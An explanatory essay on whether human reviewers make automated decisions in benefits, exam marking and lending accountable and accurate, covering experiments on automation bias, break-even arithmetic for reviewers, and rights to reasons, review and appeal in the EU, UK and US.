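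Institutions often answer for decisions their leaders never saw. A minister answers to parliament for thousands of refusals that officials signed. An exam board whose head has not read a disputed script can still have another examiner mark it and change the grade. A bank can explain its lending cut-off, correct a wrongly recorded payment and reopen the application. Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration, defines accountability as a relationship in which one party must explain and justify its conduct to another, which can ask questions, pass judgement and impose consequences. A ministry or bank can explain itself and face those consequences without having judged the case.

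The official who judged the case may be less able to answer for it. She can explain her reasoning, but she cannot change the regulations, pay compensation or find the other claimants harmed by the same mistake.

Premise 2 is still right about questions that ask for the reasons behind a judgement. If the regulations allow no exceptions to the savings limit, there is nothing to weigh, and the ministry can give Helen, whose savings are above it, a complete answer. But if they allow a waiver for hardship, she might ask why her mother's illness did not count. An official who had considered this could give a reason, and Helen could argue with it. If software decided, the ministry can only describe how the software treats letters like hers, or ask someone to read hers now. That person would be making a new judgement, which would not explain the original one. The same is true of an essay mark.

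Some philosophers look for responsibility among people senior to the reviewer. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a condition called tracing, which requires that people can trace a system's behaviour to a human who understood it and could influence it. That human could be the manager who chose a bank's loan cut-off or the minister who approved the software. On this view, a clerk's approval of each case would not make up for the lack of such a person.

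An institution may refuse to answer for its decisions even when it can. The Australian government kept using income averaging in Robodebt for years after public criticism began. Parents in the Dutch childcare benefits affair also struggled to get answers, even though officials handled cases throughout.

### Does promising a human raise acceptance?

In *The importance of the assurance that 'humans are still in the decision loop'* (2021), Naomi Aoki of the University of Tokyo reported an early online experiment that supported giving people this assurance. The experiment measured trust, however, and someone can trust a system more without wanting it to decide their claim.

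*Citizens' acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services* (Horvath, James and colleagues, 2023) reports a later experiment in which UK residents chose between systems for processing visas and parking permits. The systems differed in several features at once, including accuracy, cost, the right to appeal and the amount of human involvement. This design, called a conjoint experiment, lets researchers estimate how much each feature affects people's choices.

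More human involvement tended to raise acceptance but had less influence on how fair people thought the system was. It did little to make up for a system's other faults, such as inaccuracy. High accuracy, an appeals process, transparency and low cost raised both acceptance and perceived fairness. Oliver James said in a University of Exeter news release, *Human input boosts citizens’ acceptance of AI and perceptions of fairness*, that cost and accuracy appeared to influence respondents more strongly than concerns about humans in the loop.

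The one exception to the preference for humans came when the parking story gave administrators substantial discretion, and respondents wanted less human input. They may have worried that officials would use this discretion to favour some residents, though this is a guess. Every system combined humans with AI, so the experiment compared levels of human involvement. It did not compare some human involvement with none, a difference that may matter more to people.

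*Balancing Automation and Discretion* did include AI acting alone. In the study, 43 people used a self-service kiosk to renew an identity card and apply for social housing. AI made the decisions alone for one group and under human supervision for another, while a human decided with AI advice for the third. The groups' ratings showed no statistically significant differences, but with about 14 people in each group, the study could have detected only a very large effect. In interviews, participants said they valued human involvement but wanted it to be meaningful rather than symbolic.

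Surveys suggest a larger effect than these experiments do. In the 2023 Swiss survey, nearly four times as many people preferred AI decisions with a human check as preferred AI alone. But those respondents could choose the human check without giving anything up, whereas people in the conjoint experiment had to weigh human involvement against accuracy and expense. *Exploring citizens’ stances on AI in public services*, a Norwegian study of a welfare case, also lists confidence in human oversight and high trust in government among the reasons for positive views of AI.

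People seem to notice when the human does very little. In the UK experiment by Wuttke and colleagues, readers still felt a loss of control when a supervisor approved every welfare decision but rarely reviewed one properly. Outside experiments, though, claimants who are told "a member of staff has reviewed your claim" rarely learn what the review involved. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* asks whether oversight might therefore create unwarranted trust. If the promise of review alone makes people more willing to accept a system, an institution can gain that acceptance without giving reviewers enough time to do the job.

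### How a reviewer can add more errors than they remove

Suppose a benefits system makes 100,000 decisions a year and gets 4 per cent of them wrong. Reviewers check every decision before it takes effect. They catch 20 per cent of the errors but wrongly reverse 1 per cent of the correct decisions.

| | Before review | Decisions the reviewers change | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 4,000 | 20% | 800 fixed |
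| Correct decisions | 96,000 | 1% | 960 spoiled |

The number of wrong decisions rises from 4,000 to 4,160. The reviewers wrongly reverse only 1 per cent of correct decisions, but there are 24 correct decisions for every wrong one, so they introduce more errors than they correct.

If e is the share of decisions the system gets wrong and f is the share of correct decisions the reviewers reverse, they break even when they detect this share of the errors:

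d = f × (1 − e) ÷ e

In the example, d is 0.01 × 0.96 ÷ 0.04, or 24 per cent. The table gives the break-even rate for other systems.

| Share of decisions the system gets wrong | Detection needed if reviewers spoil 1% of correct decisions | Detection needed if they spoil 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 4.5% |
| 4% | 24% | 12% |
| 2% | 49% | 24.5% |
| 1% | 99% | 49.5% |

The more accurate the software is, the more accurate reviewers must be to improve on its decisions. If software gets only 1 per cent of decisions wrong, reviewers who wrongly overturn 1 per cent of the correct ones must catch almost every error to avoid increasing the total number of errors.

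Even if reviewers fix more errors than they introduce, the review may not be worth the staff time. At five minutes a case, 100,000 checks take about 8,300 hours. Reviewers who caught 30 per cent of the errors would fix 1,200 and introduce 960 new ones, so it would take about 35 hours of work to reduce the total by one error. If they caught 60 per cent, this would fall to about six hours. Whether six hours is too much depends on how much an error harms the claimant and what else the staff could do, such as helping people complete their forms.

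An office can do better by choosing which decisions to check. Suppose 30,000 of the decisions are refusals, and 3,000 of the 4,000 errors are among them. If the same reviewers check only the refusals, they fix 600 wrongful refusals and wrongly approve 270 claims, in less than a third of the time. The two kinds of error also do different amounts of harm. A wrongful approval costs public money and may later become a debt, but a wrongful refusal can leave someone without rent money now.

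### What happened when people checked the AI

A large experiment on lending and hiring found no overall improvement when people worked with AI. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany in 2023. Another 528 people had earlier played the applicants. In the lending version, each applicant received money that tripled in value and chose how much to pay back. The bankers then picked one applicant from each of 12 pairs and earned what one of their chosen applicants had repaid.

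About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third had advice from a "fair" AI that did not use gender or nationality, and the rest had advice from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which AI they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The warning did not make people reject the generic AI's advice more often. The professionals had favoured women when they worked without AI. This preference disappeared with the fair AI, and with the generic AI they discriminated against women. The software's bias affected the results even though a human made the final choice.

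The professionals often went against the AI's advice. Even when it graded one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the AI, but those who had its advice earned no more than those without it. The professionals also tended to favour applicants from their own country. Gaudeul and colleagues describe the reluctance to follow the AI as algorithm aversion, not automation bias, though the shift against women shows that the advice had some influence.

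The experiment gave the professionals little chance to show what they could add, because they saw the same few facts as the software. In interviews, they said their strength was judging an applicant's particular situation. A caseworker who can read a letter or phone a claimant has more to contribute.

People without training also made no better decisions with AI advice in an experiment on parole. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, asked 48 Americans whether to release people described in profiles based on real criminal records. Participants were right about 60 per cent of the time with or without the advice. The researchers had set the advice to be right only half the time, and participants agreed with 59 per cent of it. These figures imply that they rejected about half of the wrong recommendations and a third of the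 right ones. Working alone, they would have disagreed with about 60 per cent of the wrong recommendations, so the advice made them somewhat worse at avoiding those errors.

The title's claim about fairness is doubtful. When participants decided alone, their accuracy for Black and white candidates differed by an average of 27 percentage points. The gap was 17 points with AI advice and 11 when the screen also displayed how biased the AI supposedly was. But participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with advice and 32 with the bias display, and chance produces bigger gaps over fewer decisions. Unbiased participants who got 60 per cent right would show average gaps of roughly 27, 19 and 14 points by chance. Daish and colleagues ran a simulation and concluded that the different numbers of decisions did not matter, but the close match between these gaps and the observed ones suggests that the different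 numbers could explain most of the result.

*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, describes one study in which judges followed a risk assessment tool's recommendations 70 per cent of the time, and another in which some judges outperformed the algorithm. Those judges seem to have used additional information about the cases, because it helped to predict their decisions but not those of the less successful judges. The review also describes a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen in which people who saw an algorithm's recommendations made more accurate predictions than people who did not, but were still less accurate than the algorithm. Both supporters and critics of human oversight could cite that result.

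One compromise is to have a person decide only when the model's prediction is uncertain. HIIG, a Berlin research institute, considers human judgement indispensable in ambiguous credit decisions. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) examines scenarios in which a lending model flags an uncertain prediction for a human lender. If the model's data include too few past borrowers like the applicant, the lender may know something that justifies approval. But the lender may also refuse someone the model would have approved, which could leave members of minority groups worse off than if the software decided alone. The paper does not measure how often this harm occurs.

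### Why reviewers miss errors

Even reviewers who aren't lazy can show automation bias. If software is right in 96 of 100 cases, so is a reviewer who approves every decision. Disagreeing takes more work, because the reviewer has to find the error and usually explain the change. If managers count closed cases, careful reviewers also look less productive.

Wrong AI answers can mislead experts too. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) concerns court cases that a creditor can win because the other side never responded. Reviewers check details such as the debtor's address and the date of the last payment. When the AI was wrong, reviewers who had its help tended to be right less often than those who worked without it. The differences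 were small, so they suggest over-reliance but don't prove that the help did more harm than good.

A shortage of time makes this worse. Hindi (2025) reports in *Green* that Ben Green, who studies algorithms in government at the University of Michigan, has said overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review. A reviewer clearing 100 cases in a seven-and-a-half-hour day has four and a half minutes for each. That may be enough to check savings against a limit, but it is hardly enough to read a claimant's medical evidence or an A-level essay.

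A reviewer cannot detect some errors by examining a single case. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) gives the example of software that evaluates recorded job interviews and may underrate applicants whose first language is not English. Because any one low score could be deserved, overseers can detect the pattern only by comparing groups of applicants, which is a different task from approving individual scores and requires different data.

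### Green's case against relying on human oversight

TechDispatch (2025), a publication of the European Data Protection Supervisor, notes that regulators increasingly treat human involvement as a necessary safeguard. Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that this can make matters worse. He examined 41 policies and concluded that they rest on the untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. The evidence he reviews suggests that they often cannot, since they defer to bad advice and their overrides of the software are often harmful.

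Green's main objection is that rules requiring human review create a false sense of security and give legitimacy to flawed systems. For example, councillors might reject a fraud model that performs poorly in tests if it acted alone, but approve it because an official will make the final decision. If the official cannot reliably spot the model's mistakes, the review removes the main reason for refusing to buy the model without making it safe. The council and its supplier can then blame the official when something goes wrong.

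He would instead require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, before adopting one. The public would also have a say in whether to approve it. Walter (2023), in a policy brief for the German economic research institute ZEW, similarly recommends testing human oversight and not relying on it if it fails to prevent harm.

Reviewers may perform badly because of how offices treat them, so the evidence does not prove that people are incapable of overseeing software. The loan officers in Tian Lu's field experiment made more accurate and fairer decisions when someone encouraged them to question the AI, and some judges beat the algorithm. But an agency cannot assume that its own reviewers resemble the successful ones, which supports Green's demand for testing.

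It is also unclear what an agency should do when a test shows that human oversight does not work. If it removes the reviewers and keeps the software, claimants may face the same errors with no one to notice them. Green's argument makes more sense as a reason not to use the software for that decision, unless the software is accurate enough to use without a reviewer.

### When the junior reviewer takes the blame

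Madeleine Clare Elish, whom Green cites, calls a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. According to Elish, the nearest human operator can similarly protect the technology and the organisation behind it.

Suppose Priya, a junior reviewer, approves 100 benefit decisions a day. Her screen shows an automated recommendation but no reasons for it. She has to write a paragraph each time she disagrees, and her manager asks why she is slower than her colleagues. One day she approves the refusal of a man who was entitled to help with his rent, and he loses his home. The ministry finds her name on the file and announces that a member of staff failed to follow the review procedure.

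Priya judged the case in some sense, so the ministry appears to have met premise 2 of the accountability argument. But she did not choose the software, set the daily target or decide what the screen displays. She can apologise to the man, but she cannot explain why the model got his claim wrong or stop it from getting the next one wrong. Punishing her may weaken accountability if it ends the inquiry before anyone asks who set the target.

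How much a reviewer should answer for depends on how much power the job gives them. Priya would deserve some of the blame if she had half an hour for each case, full access to the file and a manager who welcomed corrections, but still approved refusals without reading them.

### What meaningful oversight requires

Green finds that policies calling for "meaningful" oversight usually expect people to be able to override the algorithm, to understand it and to avoid relying on it too much. An office could announce all of these aims without changing how anyone works. The table lists more practical requirements, with checks that an outsider such as an auditor could make.

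| Requirement | What the reviewer needs | What an auditor could check |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Power to change the result without harming their own career | Whether performance targets penalise staff who make changes |
| Information | The person's evidence, the main reasons for the output and the system's known weaknesses | Whether reviewers open the evidence before they decide |
| Time | Enough minutes to consider the evidence | Time spent on each case, compared with the length of the file |
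| Records | Feedback on which of their changes were right | How often reviewers change outputs, in which direction and for which groups |

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* adds that overseers must know they are allowed to override the system, and that their training should include cases where it is known to be wrong. The professionals Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed similarly wanted guidance on when to override the AI, and were concerned that they never found out whether their decisions had been right. They also tended to put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, so formal authority to override may achieve little if the employer would rather they did not use it.

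Records of how often reviewers change outputs are useful but easy to misread. If reviewers never change anything, the software may be excellent, or the reviewers may not be reading the files. In the worked example, the reviewers changed 1,760 of 100,000 decisions (1.76 per cent) and left the system slightly worse. Other reviewers might change the same number but fix 1,600 errors and spoil only 160 correct decisions.

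An office can test whether reviewers judge cases themselves or just follow the software by mixing in invented cases with known answers, or by asking a second person to decide some cases without seeing the software's output. The Department for Work and Pensions already does something related by sending officials control cases and hiding the risk rating. Testing has to continue after the launch, because behaviour changes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a 2018 study by Stevenson in which judges in Kentucky changed their decisions in response to a risk tool's recommendations, then gradually returned to their earlier habits.

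Such tests work best when there is an agreed correct answer. The regulations supply one for a savings limit, and a panel of senior examiners can supply a good approximation for an essay. A lender, however, does not know whether a refused borrower would have repaid. Fairness is even harder to test, because if people disagree about which outcome was fair, it is hard to prove that automation bias led the reviewer to the wrong one. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that a software provider may define fairness by a statistical measure, while the person overseeing a hiring system has to consider discrimination law, which depends more on context.

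### Is imperfect review still worth having?

A defender of human review could accept all this and still want a person to read each refusal. Helen's remaining complaint was that nobody thought about her case before the state refused her. A reviewer who reads her letter answers that complaint even if the result is the same. Horvath and colleagues note a growing body of research in which people think human involvement is needed to protect the dignity of those subject to a decision.

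This reply works only if the reviewer reads Helen's letter and the letter could change the decision. A reviewer who reads it but has no power to change anything can offer sympathy, which some claimants may value, but cannot give them a hearing.

The review that shows Helen respect may also harm other people. In the worked example, 960 people a year would get the wrong decision because a reviewer reversed a correct one. Some would lose money that the software had awarded them. They could reasonably object that they should not lose their benefit so that others can have a hearing. An office could avoid most of that harm by letting reviewers overturn the software's refusals but not its approvals.

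The office could also let people speak to someone without having staff check every decision. A caseworker could phone people whom the software is about to refuse, ask whether it has missed anything and correct the facts before the decision takes effect. This would reach fewer people than checking every decision, but the conversation might uncover facts that a reviewer with only the software's data would miss.

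## Rights to reasons, human review and appeal

People in the EU and the UK who receive an automated refusal can usually ask for an explanation and human review. Americans who are refused a loan have a right to reasons but no general right to human review. In experiments, specific reasons and a way to challenge the result make automated refusals seem fairer. However, few people use these rights, which correct mistakes only for those who do.

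### Five rights and one refused claim

Suppose Owen claims help with his rent. The regulations exclude anyone with savings above £16,000, and software refuses him because it finds £17,900 in his name. But he holds £12,000 of that in trust for his disabled brother, and the regulations do not count money held for someone else.

| Right | What it gives Owen | What he still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| To be told | He learns that software alone refused him, so no official can have noticed the trust | The reason for the refusal |
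| To get reasons | He learns that the software counted both accounts, and sees the mistake | A way to correct it |
| To be heard | He can send in the trust deed, and the office has to take it into account | A person to consider it, if software handles the reply too |
| To have a human review the decision | An official reads the deed and can change the result | Protection if the ministry's own instructions are wrong |
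| To appeal to an independent body | A tribunal outside the ministry can overrule it and order payment | Rent money while he waits |

The difference between review and appeal matters if the ministry tells its officials to count every account in a claimant's name. A conscientious reviewer would read Owen's deed, follow the instruction and refuse him again. On appeal, a tribunal would apply the regulations instead. But an appeal is of little use without reasons for the refusal, because Owen would have to guess what to argue.

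Laws often combine these rights. A right to "contest" a decision, for example, may only require someone at the same organisation to reconsider it.

### Rights in the European Union

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, EU or national law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automation must contain suitable safeguards, but Article 22 does not list them. Owen's rights in an EU country would therefore depend heavily on national benefits law.

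Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice have strengthened borrowers' rights. In the SCHUFA case (C-634/21), a bank refused someone a loan after a German credit agency, SCHUFA, supplied a poor score. SCHUFA would not disclose how it weighed the information behind the score and argued that the bank had made the decision. In December 2023 the court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the borrower could not get an explanation, because the agency would not have to give one and the bank would not know how the score was produced. The protection still applies if a bank clerk approves whatever the score implies.

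In Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), a phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. In February 2025 the court ruled that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. Chambers' *What does the ICO’s warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* summarises this as a right to a genuine explanation of the logic and results. Explaining how far different personal data would have changed the result may be enough, but simply handing over a complex formula is not. If the company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it has to show them to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's right to an explanation.

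The new Consumer Credit Directive, which EU countries had to apply from 20 November 2026, gave borrowers a more explicit right. If a lender uses automated processing to assess a consumer, she can ask for an explanation, give her point of view and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. The directive does not cover business borrowing, so a plumber borrowing to buy a work van would have to rely on the GDPR.

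The European Commission has proposed loosening Article 22 in a package of changes called the Digital Omnibus. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian workers' interests in Brussels, objects that the proposal would abandon the general ban and make automated decisions easier. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, reports in *The Digital Omnibus* that a draft compromise between EU governments no longer contained the change. The existing Article 22 remains the law while negotiations continue.

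The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including AI that assesses eligibility for essential public benefits, evaluates what students have learned or scores people's creditworthiness. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, override their outputs and stop them. Article 14 does not entitle anyone to have a person decide their case.

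Article 86 of the AI Act gives anyone significantly and adversely affected by a decision based on a high-risk system the right to ask the organisation using it for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies even if a human made the decision with AI advice, so it is broader than Article 22 of the GDPR. But the Act's definition of AI generally excludes software that only applies rules written by people. If Owen lived in the EU, the GDPR would cover his refusal, but the AI Act probably would not.

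The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* reports that on 13 May EU governments confirmed a deal to change the timetable. The amendments entered into force on 27 July, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), and moved the start to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits, exams and credit. People probably cannot use Article 86 in practice before then either, because it depends on a system being classified as high-risk, and the classification rules are also postponed.

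### Rights in the United Kingdom

The UK inherited Article 22 from the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D, which apply to decisions made from 5 February 2026 (Erskine-Fox, *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*). The ICO describes the change as a move from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards" (quoted in Inside Privacy, *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*).

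An organisation can now automate a significant decision on almost any lawful ground for using the data, and no longer needs one of three exceptions. Wiggin's *Automated Decision-Making* notes that the strict rules still apply to special category data, which includes information about health and ethnicity. A ministry can therefore automate a refusal based on savings more easily than one based on a claimant's illness. To automate a refusal based on illness, it would need either the claimant's explicit consent or both a substantial public interest and a contract or law that justifies the decision.

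Article 22C requires the same safeguards for all significant automated decisions. The organisation must give people information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. These safeguards cover the first four of Owen's rights, although "information about the decision" is vague. Under the ICO's draft guidance of March 2026, an organisation would have to give reasons specific to the decision and could not just repeat its privacy notice, according to Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM*.

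That interpretation does not yet have much legal force. The ICO's consultation closed on 29 May 2026. In August, Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reported that the regulator planned to publish final guidance that summer and that a statutory code of practice was not expected to take effect until 2027. In November, Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) still described the code as forthcoming. Courts will have to take the code into account in relevant cases, which they need not do with ordinary guidance.

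Article 22C does not create an independent appeal. Owen can appeal under benefits law, but he must normally ask the Department for Work and Pensions to reconsider before he can go to a tribunal. The plumber can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can examine whether the bank treated him fairly but does not usually overrule the bank's commercial judgement about whom to lend to.

### Rights in the United States

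American law is strongest on reasons for refusing credit, and its rules long predate the current debate about AI. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender normally has 30 days to tell an applicant the result. If it refuses credit, it must give the specific reasons or explain how to get them. It cannot just say that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score. The official commentary advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. If the lender used a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also entitles the applicant to know which agency supplied it, get a free copy and dispute errors.

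These duties apply whether a loan officer or a model made the decision, and neither law entitles the applicant to have a person reconsider it. In November 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed major changes to Regulation B. The changes concerned discrimination, including whether a lender can break the law through a neutral policy that harms one group more than another. They would not affect the duty to give reasons.

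Benefit claimants have stronger rights to a hearing. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court ruled that a state must offer welfare recipients a hearing before it stops their payments, because people without other income may be unable to live while they wait. The case concerned people already receiving welfare, so it does not entitle new applicants to payments before a decision. Programmes also have their own rules on notices and hearings.

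California has adopted broader rules for businesses that let technology replace human decision-making in areas such as lending, education and employment. These businesses must notify people beforehand, explain on request how the technology was used, and either let people opt out or offer an appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. Those already using the technology this way have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules have little effect on the three kinds of decision compared here, because they do not bind government agencies and they exempt data that a federal financial privacy law already covers, which includes much of the personal data that lenders hold.

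The table sets out the main rights as of December 2026, assuming that no human judged the case.

| | Benefit claim | Exam mark | Loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Safeguards in the national law that permits automation; challenge in a court or tribunal | GDPR rights if the exam matters enough; review and appeal under national rules | Explanation, chance to respond and human review; courts can enforce these rights |
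| UK | Information, representations, human intervention and challenge; then an independent tribunal | The same data protection rights, then exam appeals; Ofqual does not allow AI as the only marker | The same data protection rights; complaint to the ombudsman |
| US federal law | Notice and hearing under the rules of each programme; a hearing before existing welfare stops | No general right to reasons or a human marker | Specific reasons and correction of credit records; no general right to human review |
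| California's new rules | Do not cover public agencies | May cover some private institutions | Exempt much of the data that lenders use |

### Do reasons make an automated refusal seem fairer?

Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, tested this in an experiment with 4,250 people in Germany. Each participant read about three people who had applied to a public body: an asylum seeker who wanted to move closer to his sister, a mother who wanted a bilingual daycare place and a student applying for a master's course. The decision letters gave one of four kinds of reason, or none. Half the participants saw letters signed by an official, and the rest saw letters stating that the decision was fully automated.

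 The table shows all five versions, including the one without reasons. Participants rated fairness from 1 to 7.

| What the letter contained | Rise in fairness, official | Rise in fairness, software | Official's remaining lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasons | – | – | 0.58 |
| "We followed the applicable regulations" (paraphrased) | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.68 |
| The general criteria | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
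| The criteria and what would have changed the result | 0.74 | 1.10 | 0.21 |
| The criteria and what caused the result | 0.82 | 1.22 | 0.19 |

The rises are relative to a letter without reasons, and the last column comes from the paper's statistical model. Reasons about the individual case increased perceived fairness more for software than for officials, removing about two thirds of the officials' lead. By the same estimates, an automated refusal that gave a specific reason seemed about 0.6 points fairer than an official's refusal that gave none.

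The two kinds of individual reason did about equally well overall, but not for daycare. Participants found a letter saying that no place was free at the parents' chosen centres more acceptable than one saying that the parents could have had a place further away. The second letter may have seemed to blame the mother, though the experiment did not test this.

More worryingly, a sentence saying only that the decision followed the regulations also raised perceived fairness, though it does not help people find a mistake. Even detailed reasons may not help, since the British experiment on credit decisions found that people who saw a model's exact rule were worse at noticing that it was bad. An institution that wants acceptance and a claimant who wants the right result therefore need different things from an explanation.

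*Who Made That Decision and Why?* also found that some explanations can narrow the gap between humans and AI. These explanations included comparisons with similar cases, assurances that the system was certified, and descriptions of how different facts would change the result. Saying that a system is certified may make it seem fairer, but it would not tell Owen which account the software had counted.

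### Do appeals and human reviewers make a difference?

In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) told 267 online participants that a bank had refused a loan to someone called Kim. The experiment varied whether Kim got reasons, whether an employee checked cases in which the model had low confidence, and whether Kim could challenge the refusal.

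| Feature | What it affected | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons | Fairness of the information Kim received | 0.22 |
| Right to contest | Fairness of the procedure | 0.14 |
| Human oversight | Fairness of the procedure | Below 0.01, could be chance |

The effect size (partial eta squared) is roughly the share of the variation in people's ratings that a feature accounts for, excluding what the other features explain. By the usual rules of thumb, 0.14 and 0.22 are large. People's opinions of the procedure also predicted their ratings of overall fairness more strongly than their opinions of the information did, so offering an appeal may improve a system's reputation more than sending a better letter.

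Kim could contest the decision in one of two ways, either by objecting and sending new information to the same system or by having a different human make a fresh decision using the original information. Both made the procedure seem fairer, with no significant difference between them. This counts against the assumption that only a human reviewer can make the procedure seem fairer, although people rated the human review as more ethical in a further analysis.

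Neither form of appeal made participants feel that Kim had much of a voice. On a scale from −3 to 3, they rated this at −1.84 without a right to contest, −0.81 when Kim could send new information and −0.65 when a human would decide again. They liked having an appeal but apparently doubted that anyone would listen. Yurrita and colleagues also mention an earlier study by Vaccaro and others in which none of the appeal designs made people think the decision was fairer, so the benefit is uncertain.

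Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments with 7,651 participants on sentencing, bail and arbitration. People rated a decision by an algorithm as less fair than one by a human, but the gap disappeared when a human consulted the algorithm and made the final decision. Among Black liberals, the gap narrowed but did not disappear. *Fair governance with humans and machines* likewise found that people rated public decisions as least fair when a machine made them alone.

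The studies may disagree because they tested different kinds of oversight. The employee in the loan story reviewed only doubtful cases, whereas the humans in the legal cases made every final decision. People may also care more about having a human involved when someone's liberty is at stake. But Chen and colleagues found that the gap disappeared even when the human barely examined the case. They warn of "human-washing", in which nominal oversight makes a flawed system look legitimate. Their finding strengthens Green's objection that ineffective reviewers create a false sense of security.

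People want human reviewers partly because they expect to influence them. Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2023), in *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review*, found that people with a greater desire for control over their lives had a stronger preference for human review. Appeals are meant to let claimants influence a reviewer with evidence such as a trust deed, but influence through charm is less desirable because claimants who lack that skill would lose out.

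### Why few appeals do not mean few errors

In the Ada Lovelace Institute survey, 65 per cent of people said that an appeals procedure would make them more comfortable with AI. However, almost all mistakes can go uncorrected even where such a procedure exists.

Suppose a benefits office refuses 100,000 claims in a year and 5,000 of the refusals are wrong. One in ten of the people wrongly refused appeals, and 60 per cent of them win. That corrects 300 refusals and leaves 4,700. In general, if E is the number of errors, a the share of wrongly refused people who appeal and w the share of them who win:

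errors left = E × (1 − a × w)

If the tribunal never made a mistake, 4,500 errors would remain, compared with 4,100 if its accuracy stayed the same but three in ten people appealed.

The office's figures could make the system look excellent. Suppose 1 per cent of the 95,000 people correctly refused also appeal, and all of them lose.

| | Wrongly refused | Correctly refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
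| Refusals | 5,000 | 95,000 | 100,000 |
| Appeals | 500 | 950 | 1,450 |
| Successful appeals | 300 | 0 | 300 |

Only 21 per cent of appeals succeed, and the office can truthfully report that 99.7 per cent of its refusals stood. The real error rate is 5 per cent, almost 17 times the 0.3 per cent overturned on appeal.

Actual benefit appeals show a similar gap between how many people appeal and how many of them win. British ministers told parliament in early 2020 that claimants had appealed against about 10 per cent of the 4.2 million decisions on Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit, since it began in 2013, and that tribunals had overturned about 5 per cent of all decisions. Claimants won about three quarters of the cases that reached a hearing in 2019–20, according to the Ministry of Justice. That is higher than the one in two implied by the ministers' figures, partly because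 some claimants withdrew and the benefits department conceded other cases before a hearing.

In the United States, internal reconsideration reverses roughly one in seven refusals of Social Security disability benefits. At the next stage, judges find for about half the people whose cases they decide. People who give up after reconsideration therefore miss a much better chance of success, although those who continue may have stronger cases.

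Officials made the British decisions, so these figures are not error rates for software. They also don't show how many people who never appealed would have won if they had. That share would be lower than among those who did appeal if people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. But when such a large share of the people who appeal succeed, a low number of appeals is poor evidence that the original decisions were accurate.

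People have many reasons not to appeal a wrong decision. Owen may not know that trust money is exempt, or may assume the computer checked. He may miss the deadline while he looks for somewhere cheaper to live. Someone with a serious illness may not have the energy to collect evidence about it. When the sum is small, giving up can be sensible for each person, even if the ministry makes the same mistake thousands of times.

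Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects’ Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, found that people wanted help understanding a decision, support in challenging it and clarity about who was responsible. A right to reasons meets only part of the first need. An adviser would meet all three by reading the refusal letter with Owen, recognising the exemption and naming the office that must correct the mistake.

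### How to correct errors when nobody appeals

Paying claimants during an appeal removes some of the pressure to give up. This works best when an office wants to stop or cut a benefit, because it can leave the existing payments in place. In a British case about Employment and Support Allowance, claimants whom the department had found fit for work could get payments during an appeal, but not while they waited for the internal reconsideration they had to request first. In 2020 the High Court ruled that requiring these claimants to request reconsideration before appealing was unlawful.

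Payment during an appeal gives people with weak cases a reason to appeal, and those who lose may have to repay the money. It also does not help people who never appeal.

An automatic re-check can reach those people. If the office in the example re-examined all 100,000 refusals using a method that found 40 per cent of the errors, it would correct 2,000, compared with 300 through appeals. The office could reduce the work by having a second program select suspicious refusals for officials to decide. But the second program must use different information or a different method, because if both programs treat every account in Owen's name as his own, they will make the same mistake.

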